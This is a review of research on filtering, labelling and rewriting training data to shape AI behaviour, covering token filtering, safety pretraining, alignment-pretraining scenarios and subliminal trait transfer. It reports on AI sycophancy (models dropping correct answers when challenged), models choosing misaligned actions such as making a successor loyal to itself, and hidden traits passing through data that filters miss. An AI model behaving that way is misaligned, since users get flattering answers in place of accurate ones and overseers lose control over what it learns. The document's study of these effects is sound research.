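Deleting whole documents is crude, because a harmless document can contain a few unwanted sentences. GPT-2, a language model trained on English documents, learned some French because a few of those documents quoted French phrases. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, cite this as a reason to filter individual tokens. They used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous domain, and tried to remove medical capabilities while keeping biology and everything else intact.

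They compared two ways to filter a token, loss masking and removal. Ordinary training minimises −Σ log p(xₜ | x₍<ₜ₎), which is lower when the model gives each token a higher probability based on the ones before it. Loss masking multiplies each term by mₜ, which is 0 for a flagged token and 1 for the rest. Suppose "inserted the catheter" is flagged in the sentence "The nurse inserted the catheter before lunch". Under loss masking, the model isn't trained to predict those three words, but it still uses them as context to predict "before lunch", and may form a useful representation of a catheter as a result. Removal masks the loss and also replaces the flagged words with a placeholder. The model then learns nothing from them, but the text around them makes less sense.

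Labelling single tokens is harder than labelling documents. Rathi and Radford used a sparse autoencoder, which splits a model's activations into many features that people can describe. They marked a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two medical features, and extended the label to neighbouring tokens that activated one. They then trained a small classifier to reproduce these labels across the corpus with less computation. When they flipped some labels at random, even a small increase in errors made the filter much less effective. In larger models, lowering the threshold for filtering a token could make up for a poor classifier, but it also made the models somewhat worse at everything else they learned.

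The models ranged from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, and the effect of filtering was measured as a compute slowdown. This is the compute used to train a filtered model divided by the compute an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss on medical text. For the largest models, removing tokens gave a slowdown of about 7,000-fold, compared with about 30-fold for removing documents. The gap between filtered and unfiltered models grew with model size under both methods.

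The 7,000 figure is probably less precise than it looks. The models follow a recipe in which compute grows with the square of the parameter count, so one seven-thousandth of the largest model's compute would train a model of about 22 million parameters. The smallest model compared has 61 million, so the figure appears to be extrapolated. It also measures how much ability the filter removed, not how hard the ability is to restore. In the fine-tuning tests, models trained with token removal needed 13 times as many tokens to regain the ability as models treated with a leading method for erasing knowledge after training. Models trained with document filtering needed 1.5 times as many.

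Other tests also indicate that the token filter worked. The largest token-filtered models scored near chance on two medical exams. Their scores dropped slightly in biology but not in other subjects. When asked open questions about health, the models used medical words, but almost always wrongly. One answer described bone cysts as a kind of bacteria.

Rathi and Radford note that they trained their classifier to find tokens that are about medicine, although their goal is to remove the tokens that make a model better at medicine. A notice of a hospital's opening hours is about medicine but teaches almost none, while a passage on how to interpret a test with many false positives may improve a model's diagnoses without naming a disease. Research on protein models shows that permitted data can also restore part of a removed ability. Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned a filtered model on laboratory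 measurements of non-viral proteins only, and this closed 63% of the gap between its performance on viral proteins and that of the original unfiltered model. On a separate set of viral measurements, it closed 33% of the gap.

The filter changed what the models represent. Rathi and Radford fitted linear probes to the filtered models' activations, and these distinguished medical tokens from others almost as well as in an unfiltered model. The same kind of probe did poorly at distinguishing text about neurology from text about infectious disease. The filtered models apparently represented the medical domain only coarsely, without its internal detail. Rathi and Radford suspect that this coarse representation is little more than a difference between tokens the model has trained on and tokens it hasn't.

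### Unsafe images from safe parts

Filtering is much less effective at preventing unwanted outputs that, unlike answers to a medical exam, don't require specific facts. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) trained the same image generator on datasets with different shares of unsafe images, as labelled by an automated judge. They then gave each model 1,000 safe prompts and 9,000 prompts meant to elicit unsafe images.

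The model's outputs were unsafe 26.4% of the time when 9.6% of the training images were unsafe, 20.6% when 1.2% were, and 16.6% when none were. The share of unsafe images mattered more than their number. The same 96,000 unsafe images led to 20.6% unsafe outputs in a collection of eight million images and 26.2% in a collection of one million. On the safe prompts, every model produced about 1% unsafe images, so a test with ordinary prompts would have missed the effect.

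Friedrich and colleagues tested whether the 16.6% arose because the judge had missed some unsafe images. They kept only images that four different judges all rated safe, which removed another 14.7% of the supposedly clean collection, but the rate fell only to 13.6%. They also tested whether the cause was their use of training images generated by other AI models. When they used real photographs that the original judge had rated safe, the rate rose to 23.1%.

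Some of the remainder comes from the text encoder that the generator uses to read prompts, which other developers had trained on other data that the filter never touched. Replacing it with an encoder trained to suppress unsafe meanings brought the rate down to 9.6%. But when Friedrich and colleagues found an "unsafe" direction in the original encoder's output and removed it, the rate did not fall, going from 15.6% to 16.8%. They conclude that the generator itself can combine safe elements into unsafe pictures. They reached this conclusion mainly by ruling out alternatives, and did not trace how the model composes any particular image. For example, a model that has learned to draw weapons from museum photographs and crowds from street scenes might combine the two into a picture of an attack.

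The results for different categories of harm fit this account. Nudity and sexual content in the outputs rose and fell with the share of unsafe training images, while hateful images and images of self-harm showed no clear relation to it. A model has to have seen some things, such as nudity, to draw them, but whether a scene humiliates someone depends on how ordinary things are combined in it.

Further training undid part of the benefit. Friedrich and colleagues fine-tuned every model on a small set of attractive pictures that all four judges rated entirely safe. The cleanest model's rate of unsafe images rose by 8.7 percentage points, from 16.6% to 25.3%. Rates for the other models trained on about eight million images rose by 4.4 to 6.0 points, so the cleanest model still had the lowest rate of the group, but by a smaller margin. The researchers suggest that fine-tuning made the models better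 at producing realistic pictures, including those requested in the adversarial prompts. If so, the cleanest model had produced fewer unsafe images partly because it was less skilled at producing realistic pictures, and nothing in it prevented further training from improving that skill.

### An absence is not a prohibition

Glarou and Jaggi point out that filtering out a domain gives a model no explicit signal about how to behave in that domain. Its behaviour there is whatever training on the remaining data produces. Developers who filter data are therefore deliberately creating the underspecification described in the previous section.

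In a simple model of a chatbot, k is the relevant information available to it, from its weights and the prompt combined, and h is the harmfulness of the request. Without filtering, the weights supply 1 and the prompt 0, so k = 1 and the chatbot can help with a weapon. Filtering reduces what the weights supply to 0, so the chatbot can't help and passes a behavioural test. But if a user pastes in a document that supplies 1, then k = 1 again and the chatbot helps as before. Its answer never depends on h. A chatbot with a represented prohibition would refuse whenever h was high, whatever k was, and editing its internal representation of h would switch the refusal on and off.

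The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* behaved like the first chatbot. Their behaviour changed on questions they had to answer from memory, and it changed back when the passage was in the prompt. The medical models' failures show the same thing. They answered health questions wrongly, and declined them only after the researchers trained them to. A wrong answer may be as good as a refusal when the question is about weapons, but it can do harm when the question is about health.

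Glarou and Jaggi filtered medical documents out of the pretraining data and used some of them to supply the training signal that filtering lacks. Once every 50 steps, they took a step that made the model worse at predicting those documents. The model, which had about a billion parameters, then needed 2.09 million tokens of medical text to match an unfiltered one, about 20 times as many as after filtering alone. The added steps made medical knowledge harder to restore, but they trained the model to predict medical text badly rather than to recognise a medical request and decline.

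Filtering has one advantage over training a model to refuse. Fine-tuning a model for another purpose can undo a refusal it learned late in training, as happened with circuit breaking, but the model will still lack the filtered facts unless something supplies them.

A constraint therefore amounts to missing knowledge when it limits what the model can supply from memory, and when the facts are specific, appear in only a small share of the documents and cannot be inferred from the rest. A private person's phone number is close to the ideal case. Detailed technical knowledge about weapons fits fairly well, as long as nobody supplies it in the prompt or through further training. O'Brien and colleagues similarly expect filtering to work for precise scientific knowledge but not for what they call propensities, such as toxicity or a willingness to comply with harmful requests, which a model can show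 without knowing anything in particular. They formed this hypothesis by comparing their results with other groups' attempts to filter toxic text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also says that filtering seems to work better for broad domains of knowledge than for narrower behaviours.

Filtering the training data cannot enforce many rules. It cannot control what the model does with a document that the user provides, because the model gets the document's contents from the user. It also cannot enforce a rule that depends on who is asking, since a teacher and a poisoner may need the same chemistry. Nor can it prevent insults and lies, which need only ordinary words. Some traits also pass from one model to another through data in which no filter can find them.

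Filtering alone may not enforce the résumé rule either. In the toy screener, deleting every gender cue from the training data left the weight on gender unchanged. A screener trained from scratch may start with that weight near 0 and largely ignore gender cues in deployment, but one that already uses them will keep using them. To correct it, the developer has to add or keep examples in which gender doesn't predict skill.

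Developers already divide the work roughly this way. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an open-weight language model with 501 billion parameters. The company filtered sexual content and sensitive personal data from the pretraining corpus, but postponed filters for specific harms until future models. After pretraining, it taught the model to refuse harmful requests, using examples of such requests and how to answer them.

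## Keeping harmful data and labelling or rewriting it

A model trained on a filtered corpus does not learn what to do when harmful material turns up in a prompt. A developer can instead keep the material and label it, rewrite it or pair it with a refusal, so that the model learns how to respond. People who favour this approach often argue that a model must represent a forbidden thing well to avoid it. There is fair evidence that training on harmful data gives a model a clearer internal concept of harm, but less evidence that a clearer concept makes it behave better.

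### Labels in the training text

One early form of labelling is conditional training. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, compared it with filtering and several changes to the loss. They wanted to keep undesirable text because filtering it can reduce a model's capabilities, make it less robust and amplify some social biases. In conditional training, a classifier scores every sentence, and the developer puts a "good" marker before sentences that score above a threshold and a "bad" marker before the rest. The model then learns to predict the marked text by maximising the usual objective, log π(c¹, x¹, …, cⁿ, xⁿ), where xⁱ is a sentence and cⁱ is its marker. When people use the model, it generates text that follows a "good" marker.

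Suppose 20 of 1,000 training sentences are toxic. A model that perfectly imitates all 1,000 without markers writes a toxic sentence 2% of the time. If the classifier marks 18 of the 20 as bad and everything else as good, 982 sentences carry the good marker and 2 of those are toxic. A model that perfectly imitates this marked data writes a toxic sentence about 0.2% of the time when started from the good marker. But conditional training leaves the model able to write toxic sentences, because it also learns from the 18 marked bad, and anyone can get such sentences by starting it from the bad marker.

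Korbak and colleagues trained models of 124 million parameters on 3.3 billion tokens. The average classifier-scored toxicity of the models' text fell from 0.0141 with ordinary training to 0.0011 with conditional training. The same classifier had assigned the training labels, so the score would miss any toxicity that the classifier overlooks. Filtering was competitive with conditional training on behaviour, but it reduced capability the most on two of the three tasks. Labels also worked better when they covered all of training. On a score for leaking personal information, where lower is better, the model with labels throughout reached 0.0013, compared with 0.0018 when labels began halfway and 0.0023 when they covered only about the last tenth. None of the models was secure against an automated attacker, which kept finding more effective prompts over ten rounds with no sign of a plateau.

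### Toxic data and the concept of toxicity

These results concern behaviour. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, looked at the representation as well. They reasoned that if a corpus contains little toxic text, the network may give toxicity a direction that overlaps with the directions of commoner concepts. Pushing activations away from toxicity would then disturb everything else. They defined the entanglement of concept i, with unit direction vᵢ, as its largest overlap with any other concept:

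Eᵢ = max over j ≠ i of |vᵢ · vⱼ|.

This is 0 if the direction is at right angles to all the others, and 1 if it points the same way as another direction or exactly the opposite way. Opposites count because pushing towards "polite" also pushes away from "rude".

When a network has more concepts than dimensions, the Welch bound gives a lower limit on the largest overlap, or entanglement, between any two concepts' directions. For N directions in M dimensions, it is at least √((N − M)/((N − 1)M)). With 12 concepts in 4 dimensions, this is √(8/44), or about 0.43. One concept can avoid overlap entirely if its direction is at right angles to the other 11, but those 11 then have to share three dimensions, and their bound rises to √(8/30), or about 0.52.

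Li and colleagues first trained small transformers on sequences from three random processes. The transformers had 12 features to represent in a four-dimensional running total. One process was made rarer than the other two, by varying amounts. Its features were more entangled than those of the other two, whose entanglement averaged about 0.8. As the rare process's share of the data grew, the entanglement of its features fell towards that average.

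They then trained a series of language models with the Olmo-1B design, each with about a billion parameters. Every model received the same amount of clean web text. The researchers added posts from 4chan, a forum known for abusive language, in amounts ranging from 0 to 25% of the total data in steps of 5 percentage points. They fitted a linear probe to each attention head to separate toxic from harmless statements. On average, the probes were about one percentage point more accurate in the model with 25% 4chan data than in the clean one. More heads also reached high accuracy, which matters more because those are the heads a developer would choose to edit. In each model, the researchers also listed the 50 vocabulary items closest to the best probe's direction. About 6 were toxic in the clean model and 11 in the model with 25% 4chan data.

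To test whether this helped with control, they steered the 30 selected heads away from toxicity while the model generated text. The table gives toxicity on a scale from 0 to 100 for two sets of prompts. It also gives the loss on ordinary text, which rises as steering damages the model's general ability.

| Training data | Steering | Toxicity, ToxiGen | Toxicity, RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
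| Clean | None | 41.40 | 31.15 | 2.60 |
| Clean | Weak | 36.30 | 24.83 | 2.63 |
| Clean | Medium | 28.31 | 20.41 | 2.72 |
| Clean | Strong | 19.82 | 13.33 | 2.88 |
| 10% 4chan | None | 49.50 | 46.08 | 2.62 |
| 10% 4chan | Weak | 16.25 | 20.09 | 2.65 |
| 10% 4chan | Medium | 8.19 | 14.28 | 2.85 |
| 10% 4chan | Strong | 2.63 | 7.11 | 3.23 |

Without steering, the model trained with 4chan data was more toxic than the clean model. With weak steering, it was less toxic on ToxiGen than the clean model under strong steering, and its loss was much lower. The advantage was smaller on RealToxicityPrompts, where the clean model reached nearly the same toxicity with a loss of 2.72, compared with 2.65 for the model trained with 4chan data. Above 10% 4chan data, toxicity under steering rose again but stayed below the clean model's.

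Steering edits activations directly, so these results show that the output depends on the directions the researchers found, which probe accuracy alone could not show. They do not show that the directions are less entangled, because Li and colleagues measured entanglement only in the small transformers, and a probe can separate two classes well even along a direction that overlaps with others. Less entanglement should mean less collateral damage, yet in the table, medium steering raised the loss more in the model with 4chan data (by 0.23) than in the clean one (by 0.12). The same setting may have produced larger shifts in the first model, which would explain both the greater effect on toxicity and the greater damage.

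The better concept of toxicity made the model easier for someone else to correct, but did not lead it to avoid toxicity on its own. Further training could sometimes correct it too. After preference optimisation with DPO, toxicity on ToxiGen was 38.86 for the clean model and 27.45 for the one with 10% 4chan data. After supervised fine-tuning, the gap was under two points.

### Rewriting, refusals and warning tags

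A developer who keeps harmful material can change what the model learns from it. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) scored web text for harmfulness from 0 to 5. They had a language model rewrite text that scored 1 to 3, keeping the facts and adding context about the harm. For example, the caption of a postcard showing a lynching in 1920 became a conversation in which a parent explains the picture to a child. They turned text that scored 4 or 5 into dialogues in which a user asks for something harmful and an assistant refuses and explains why. They also turned these dialogues into essays, which they called moral education.

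They also inserted a special warning token at random at 5% of the positions in unsafe text, and never in safe text. A model trained on this data learns to predict the token where the text is harmful, and a procedure called SafeBeam uses those predictions to choose what the model writes. SafeBeam extends several candidate continuations in parallel, discards the half after which the token is most probable, and keeps the most likely of the rest.

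Maini and colleagues measured how often models with 1.7 billion parameters complied with harmful requests after fine-tuning on school mathematics, since even harmless fine-tuning can make models refuse less often. A model pretrained on raw text complied 38.8% of the time, and one pretrained only on text with a score of 0 complied 43.8% of the time. Adding rewritten text to the safe text brought the rate to 33.6%, adding refusals brought it to 25.1%, and adding the essays brought it to 20.0%. The rate was about 8% with tags throughout pretraining and about 30% when the researchers introduced the tags only during fine-tuning.

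Of these results, the rise from 38.8% to 43.8% bears most directly on whether a model must represent harm to avoid it. Maini and colleagues attribute the rise to the model never having trained on unsafe patterns. The later improvements have a simpler explanation, because refusals and moral essays teach the tested behaviour directly. The tags were meant to give safe and unsafe text distinct internal representations, but the evidence that they did so is a lower compliance rate, which could also occur if the model had learned to refuse without separating the two kinds of text any more clearly.

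### When the lessons begin

Several of the same researchers later examined the representations in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026). They trained models of 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens, using only safe text for the first 0, 20, 60 or 100% of the tokens and then a mixture that included the rewritten text, refusals and tagged passages. The 100% model never received the mixture, so it amounts to a model trained on filtered data.

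They fitted linear probes to the last layer to separate web passages that another language model had rated safe from those it had rated unsafe. The probes separated the passages most cleanly when the interventions started at 0%, though this effect was pronounced with tags and slight without them. Under ordinary sampling, however, the safest models straight after pretraining were those whose interventions started at 20% or 60%, and the safe-only model was the least safe. A middle start was still better after instruction tuning, and a start at 20% was best after fine-tuning on mathematics. But under SafeBeam, starting at 0% was best at all three stages.

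So the model with the most readable concept of harm did not behave best under ordinary sampling. The way tags work may explain this. As with any token, the tag's probability rises with the inner product f(x)ᵀg(tag) at the last layer, so training must make this product larger in unsafe text than in safe text. The tag's vector g(tag) then separates the two, so tagging effectively trains a linear probe into the last layer. That part of the loss doesn't require the model to use the same direction when it chooses between complying and refusing. This explanation covers only the last layer, but Sam and colleagues found similar trends in the first and middle layers, with weaker separation.

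For example, two models might each refuse when a weighted harmfulness value exceeds 2. In the early-start model, a harmful request produces a value of 10, but the refusal mechanism weights it by 0.1, giving 1, so the model complies. In the late-start model, the same request produces a value of 4 with a weight of 1, so the model refuses. Harm is easier to detect with a probe in the early-start model. SafeBeam also works better on that model because it uses the tag's probability, bypassing the weak connection to refusal.

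*Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) makes a related distinction: a model that has lost its refusals through harmful fine-tuning may still contain information about harm while it gives harmful answers. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) presents evidence that alignment training reorganises how a model encodes harmfulness, so the encoding learned in pretraining may not be the one that governs the model's behaviour in use.

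Sam and colleagues also hypothesize that the mismatch arises because early interventions may compete with learning basic language and leave the model with shallow rules of thumb, while later ones can build on concepts that have already formed. They did not edit the models' activations, so the experiment does not show whether refusals depended on the direction their probes found. The timing comparison is also confounded because starting earlier means more intervention text in total. However, quantity alone cannot explain the results, since starting at 20% or 60% often worked better than starting at 0%.

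Cleaner separation did not always help SafeBeam either. When the researchers used an algorithm to find strings of characters that provoked harmful answers, SafeBeam resisted the attacks best in models whose interventions had started at 20% or 60%. The probes had measured separation on ordinary web text, and an optimised attack can push activations into regions where that measurement is of little use.

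### Documents about how AI behaves

Some constraints concern how an AI system should handle power or oversight, and web text contains many stories in which AI systems behave badly. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether these stories make models behave badly too. They trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text and 50 billion tokens of higher-quality material. One model received all of this data, and another received a version with most discussion of AI removed. Two more received the unfiltered data plus synthetic documents, about 1% of all tokens, in which AI systems faced high-stakes choices. The AI systems acted well in the documents given to one model and badly in those given to the other.

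In each of 4,174 scenarios, such as deciding whether to make a successor system loyal to its developers or to itself, the models chose between an aligned and a misaligned action. The researchers had generated documents for 2,671 of the scenarios, roughly 2,800 of each kind per scenario, and held out the other 1,503. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before any post-training.

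| Training data | Scenarios with matching documents | Held-out scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

Random guessing would pick the aligned action 50% of the time, so the unfiltered model preferred it only slightly. Training on documents about aligned AI produced a strong preference for it, even in scenarios that no document described. Documents about misaligned AI had a small effect that did not extend to such scenarios.

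Post-training narrowed the differences but did not remove them. With a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless answers, the unfiltered model chose the misaligned action 34% of the time and the model with aligned documents 9% of the time. Developers may not need to repeat pretraining to get most of this benefit. When the researchers added the aligned documents only during about the last 1% of training, the post-trained model scored 15.2% for misalignment, compared with 13.2% when they included the documents throughout. Adding the documents lowered average performance on seven tests of general ability by two to four points.

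These results partly support the case for exposure to bad behaviour. After post-training, the model trained on documents about misaligned AI was less misaligned than the unfiltered model, and Tice and colleagues suggest that this effect may resemble the one Li and colleagues found. But a model trained on filtered data and the aligned documents did about as well as one trained on the aligned documents and all the natural discussion of AI, so the web's stories about dangerous machines were apparently unnecessary. The filtered model still learned what misbehaviour looks like, because the aligned documents often describe an AI considering the misaligned action and rejecting it.

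All of this evidence is about behaviour. Tice and colleagues did not probe or edit the models' activations, though they released the models so that others could. A model could choose the aligned action because it represents a rule against deceiving people, or because it has learned what an AI assistant typically does in the stories it trained on. The researchers describe their measure as the behaviour a model predicts for an assistant, which is closer to the second possibility. Fiction about kind and steadfast AI companions helped far less than direct descriptions of what an AI did and why, perhaps because the descriptions were more like the test.

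### Whether filtering makes refusal harder to learn

If a model needs plenty of harmful data to learn to avoid harm, filtering a domain out of its training data should make it harder to teach the model to refuse questions about that domain. Rathi and Radford tested this on 1.8-billion-parameter models trained with medical content filtered out. They fine-tuned the models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary requests, then tested them on new examples of both.

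The model trained with token removal, which replaces medical words with a placeholder, refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, but did not refuse ordinary requests noticeably more often. The model trained with loss masking, where it still reads medical words but does not learn to predict them, refused health questions slightly less often than the unfiltered model. The model trained on filtered documents generalised poorly and refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions.

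Rathi and Radford argue that this does not contradict Li and colleagues. A model that lacks medical training can refuse medical questions just by telling unfamiliar words from familiar ones. It cannot detect toxicity this way, since an insult can consist entirely of words that also occur in harmless text. The model has to recognise how a sentence uses those words, and it needs examples to do that.

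The distinction between a body of knowledge and an attitude explains part of the evidence. It fits the filtered models' difficulty in telling neurology from infectious disease, since both are unfamiliar. It also fits Maini and colleagues' finding that training on safe text alone raised compliance with harmful requests, many of which use everyday language. But it doesn't explain why only token removal made refusal easier to learn, since medicine is a body of knowledge however it is filtered. A better predictor may be how sharply the filter divides familiar words from unfamiliar ones. Token removal divides them most sharply, because the model hardly ever reads a medical word during pretraining. Loss masking leaves those words in the model's context, and document filtering leaves many of them in documents that are mostly about something else.

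The unfiltered model's result fits poorly with the broader claim that a model can more easily avoid what it represents well. That model had trained on the most medical text and could distinguish medical topics best, yet it learned to refuse half as readily as the model with token removal. Knowing a subject may even make refusal harder to learn, because the model's well-trained answer competes with declining. The results of Tice and colleagues also blur the distinction between attitudes and knowledge. A willingness to deceive or seek power is closer to an attitude than to a body of knowledge, but removing text about AI lowered the rate of misaligned choices. None of these studies applied the same filter and the same refusal test to both toxicity and medicine, which would test the distinction directly.

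How much a model must represent therefore depends on which requests it should refuse. If a developer wants it to refuse every medical question, it only needs to recognize roughly what is unfamiliar, and filtering can make that recognition more accurate. A developer may instead want the model to explain how vaccines work but refuse to explain how to make a virus spread faster. Both requests may be equally unfamiliar to a model with no knowledge of virology, so training it to refuse one would probably make it refuse the other. Teaching this distinction requires training data that covers both allowed and prohibited material and marks which is which.

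## Traits that pass through filtered data

Filtering and labelling both depend on a person or classifier judging each training example. This works when individual examples show the unwanted behaviour. But a model can also learn a behaviour that no single example shows, so a developer can approve every example in a dataset and still train a model that has the unwanted behaviour.

### Sycophancy in OLMo 3

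Suppose a chatbot must not abandon a correct answer just because the user objects. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) measured how often OLMo 3 breaks this rule. OLMo 3 is a family of language models whose developers published the training data and a copy of the model from each stage. The researchers chose 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model in the study answered correctly, challenged each answer with a reply such as "Are you sure?", and counted how often the model switched to a wrong answer. The 7-billion-parameter model switched 12% of the time after supervised fine-tuning and 32% of the time after direct preference optimisation (DPO).

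Almost half of the DPO data came from a recipe called delta learning. For each prompt, a strong model (Qwen3-32B) wrote the response that training should favour, and a weak one (Qwen3-0.6B) wrote the response it should disfavour. The student model is meant to learn from the difference between the two responses, which would let it improve even when both of the models that wrote them are worse than it is.

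DPO implicitly gives each response y a reward r(y) = β ln(π(y)/π₀(y)), where π is the model in training, π₀ is the model before DPO, and β is a constant. Training raises the reward of the chosen response relative to the rejected one. If one teacher C writes every chosen response and another teacher R writes every rejected one, the reward that best fits the preference labels is ln(p_C(y)/p_R(y)), which is positive for any response that C is more likely to write than R. Suppose a certain phrasing appears in 4% of C's responses and 1% of R's. It adds ln 4, or about 1.4, to a response's reward, although it is rare in both teachers. A phrasing that both teachers use half the time adds nothing, because ln 1 = 0. The model in training therefore learns every difference between the teachers, including those the developer never meant to teach.

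Qwen3-32B gave in to challenges 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B. To test whether this mattered, Blank and colleagues trained 15 students on responses from different pairs of teachers. The log ratio of the two teachers' sycophancy rates accounted for 76% of the variation in the students' rates. They also swapped the labels on the original pairs. The student gave in 35% of the time when Qwen3-32B's responses were the chosen ones and 0.6% of the time when Qwen3-0.6B's were. Both students trained on the same text, so a filter that scores each response separately would have given both datasets the same scores.

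Most of DPO's increase came from the contrast between chosen and rejected responses. Supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses alone produced less than half of that increase, while six other methods that learn from contrasts produced at least as much as DPO.

The effect depends on the recipe and on the kind of sycophancy. Tülu 3, another open model, used response pairs that a judge model had picked from the outputs of a large pool of teachers, and its sycophancy fell slightly during DPO. When Blank and colleagues regenerated the responses with the two Qwen models, its sycophancy more than doubled. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) used three other tests, covering repeated rebuttals, political and philosophical opinions, and personal advice. OLMo 3 scored between 60% and 84% on these before DPO, which added only two to four percentage points. Better preference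 pairs would therefore leave much of OLMo 3's sycophancy in place.

### The search for the responsible examples

Nothing in the OLMo 3 preference data looks like the sycophancy the model learned, and the visible signal in the data points slightly away from it. Blank and colleagues found that only 4% of the examples had more than one turn, and that a user corrected a fact in only 11 examples and was typically right in those. A judge model classified 5.9% of chosen responses and 6.4% of rejected ones as agreeing with a stance the user had taken. When just one response in a pair endorsed a false premise, it was the chosen one only 10.6% of the time.

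The researchers then used activations to look for the training pairs responsible, following a method from Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution*. They computed the average difference between the activations of the models before and after DPO when answering challenged questions. For each training pair, they also subtracted the activations on the rejected response from those on the chosen one. If this difference pointed in the same direction as the change in the model, they suspected the pair of contributing to sycophancy. Filtering out 30,000 pairs with this method had reduced a different harmful behaviour by 63% in an earlier OLMo model, but removing as many as 60,000 pairs had little effect on sycophancy.

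Fel and colleagues replicated the failure. Their judge model flagged less than 1% of the responses as sycophantic, and more of those were rejected than chosen. They also built a better concept direction by contrasting replies in which the model gave in with replies in which it held firm. Steering along this direction moved the rate of giving in anywhere from 0% to 90%, so the model's behaviour clearly depended on it. But removing the 30,000 pairs that the direction ranked highest reduced sycophancy only slightly. The words that activated it most strongly in the training data looked much like those that activated a random direction. A direction can thus control a behaviour without revealing which examples taught it. (Fel and colleagues did prevent the increase by penalising the model's reliance on this direction during training.)

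The best explanation is that nearly every pair carries a little of the signal. Blank and colleagues needed at least 75,000 randomly chosen pairs to reach the full level of sycophancy, so a developer could delete over 70% of the dataset at random without reducing it. As a remedy, they suggest choosing teachers with similar rates of sycophancy, which requires the developer to know in advance which trait to measure.

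### Subliminal learning

Cloud and colleagues (2025) found that a trait could still pass from one model to another after they removed every visible reference to it from the training data. They called this subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) repeats the design. The researchers instruct a teacher model to love cats, then have it continue lists of random three-digit numbers. They discard any continuation that contains anything except such numbers and separators. They fine-tune a student, which starts as a copy of the same model without the instruction, on 10,000 of the remaining lists. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it names cats more often than it did before fine-tuning.

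A filter for the word "cat" would remove nothing from this data. The trait transferred most strongly when teacher and student started from the same weights, and Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps explain why.

Suppose both models start with weights θ₀. The teacher acquires the trait in one small gradient step, Δ_T = −η∇L(θ₀), where L is a loss that falls as the trait grows stronger. This step also changes the teacher's outputs on unrelated inputs, such as lists of numbers. For a small step, that change is approximately JΔ_T, where J contains the derivatives of those outputs with respect to the weights. The student then takes one small step to match the teacher's outputs. As Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, write it, with α setting the size of the step,

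Δ_S = αJᵀJΔ_T.

Multiplying by the teacher's step gives

Δ_T · Δ_S = α‖JΔ_T‖² ≥ 0.

A squared length cannot be negative, so the student never moves against the teacher's step. The teacher's step points in the direction that lowers L, so to a first approximation the student's step cannot raise L, whatever the unrelated inputs are.

In a network with two weights, suppose the teacher's step is (3, 1) and J = (1, 2). The teacher's output on the unrelated input changes by 3×1 + 1×2 = 5. With α = 0.1, the student's step is 0.1 × 5 × (1, 2) = (0.5, 1). Its dot product with the teacher's step is 3×0.5 + 1×1 = 2.5, so the student has moved partly towards the trait without training on any example of it. If J were (1, −3), the teacher's output would not change, and the student's weights would not change either.

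The guarantee requires a shared start because the same J has to appear twice. A student with different weights might have J = (1, −4). Trained to raise its output by the same 5, it would take the step 0.1 × 5 × (1, −4) = (0.5, −2), and the product with the teacher's step would be 1.5 − 2 = −0.5. The theorem also assumes that both steps are small enough for the outputs to change linearly, and that the student is trained to match the teacher's outputs directly, but language-model experiments take thousands of steps and usually train on sampled text.

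Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested subliminal learning over many training steps. They trained a teacher to recognise handwritten digits and gave it three spare outputs with no assigned meaning. A student with the same starting weights learned to match only the spare outputs, on images of random noise. It then recognised digits with 55% accuracy, where chance is 10%. The gradients for matching the spare outputs and for recognising digits were almost at right angles, with an average cosine of 0.0075, but the cosine was positive on 78% of steps. When the researchers removed the component that the two gradients shared at each step, accuracy fell to 10%, while the student matched the spare outputs as well as before. Removing this component required labelled digits, so a developer could use the method only for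 a trait that they can already measure.

### What carries the trait

In language models, a trait seems to pass from teacher to student as a shift in activations along a concept direction. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) measured the difference between a teacher's average activations with and without an instruction to love an animal. Fine-tuning a student on the teacher's numbers shifted its activations in nearly the same direction. Resetting the student's activations along that direction to their original values removed more than half of the learned preference. When the researchers deleted the direction from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, almost nothing transferred. They also explain why a trait rarely passes to an unrelated model: the vector that represents owls in one model also affects which numbers it writes, but the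 same numbers need not be linked to owls in another model.

Researchers disagree about how much this threatens ordinary training. Most experiments fine-tune the student with LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small add-on to them. Nief and colleagues found that the effect was strongest at a certain add-on size and vanished when they trained all the weights. The effect also depended on the system prompt. A student fine-tuned on numbers from a teacher model that favored wolves mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers when given the system prompt used in training, but in only 13% when the researchers removed it. Before fine-tuning, the rate was 9%.

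Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, did get transfer when training all the weights of a 160-million-parameter model. Transfer also occurred between models with different starting weights, data, sizes and architectures, but it was usually much weaker. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of the students preferred the target animal more strongly than any control student did, by a median of 35 percentage points. When the starting weights and the order of the data both differed, 19% did, by a median of less than one point.

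Traits can pass between models more easily through richer data. *Subliminal Learning Across Models* describes a model that answered open-ended questions with a hidden preference for a subject such as New York City or Ronald Reagan. The researchers removed every answer that mentioned the subject, even implicitly. Three other models trained on the remaining answers, two of them from different families, still picked up the preference. A developer who generates training data with another company's model therefore cannot rely on the difference between the models to block such traits.

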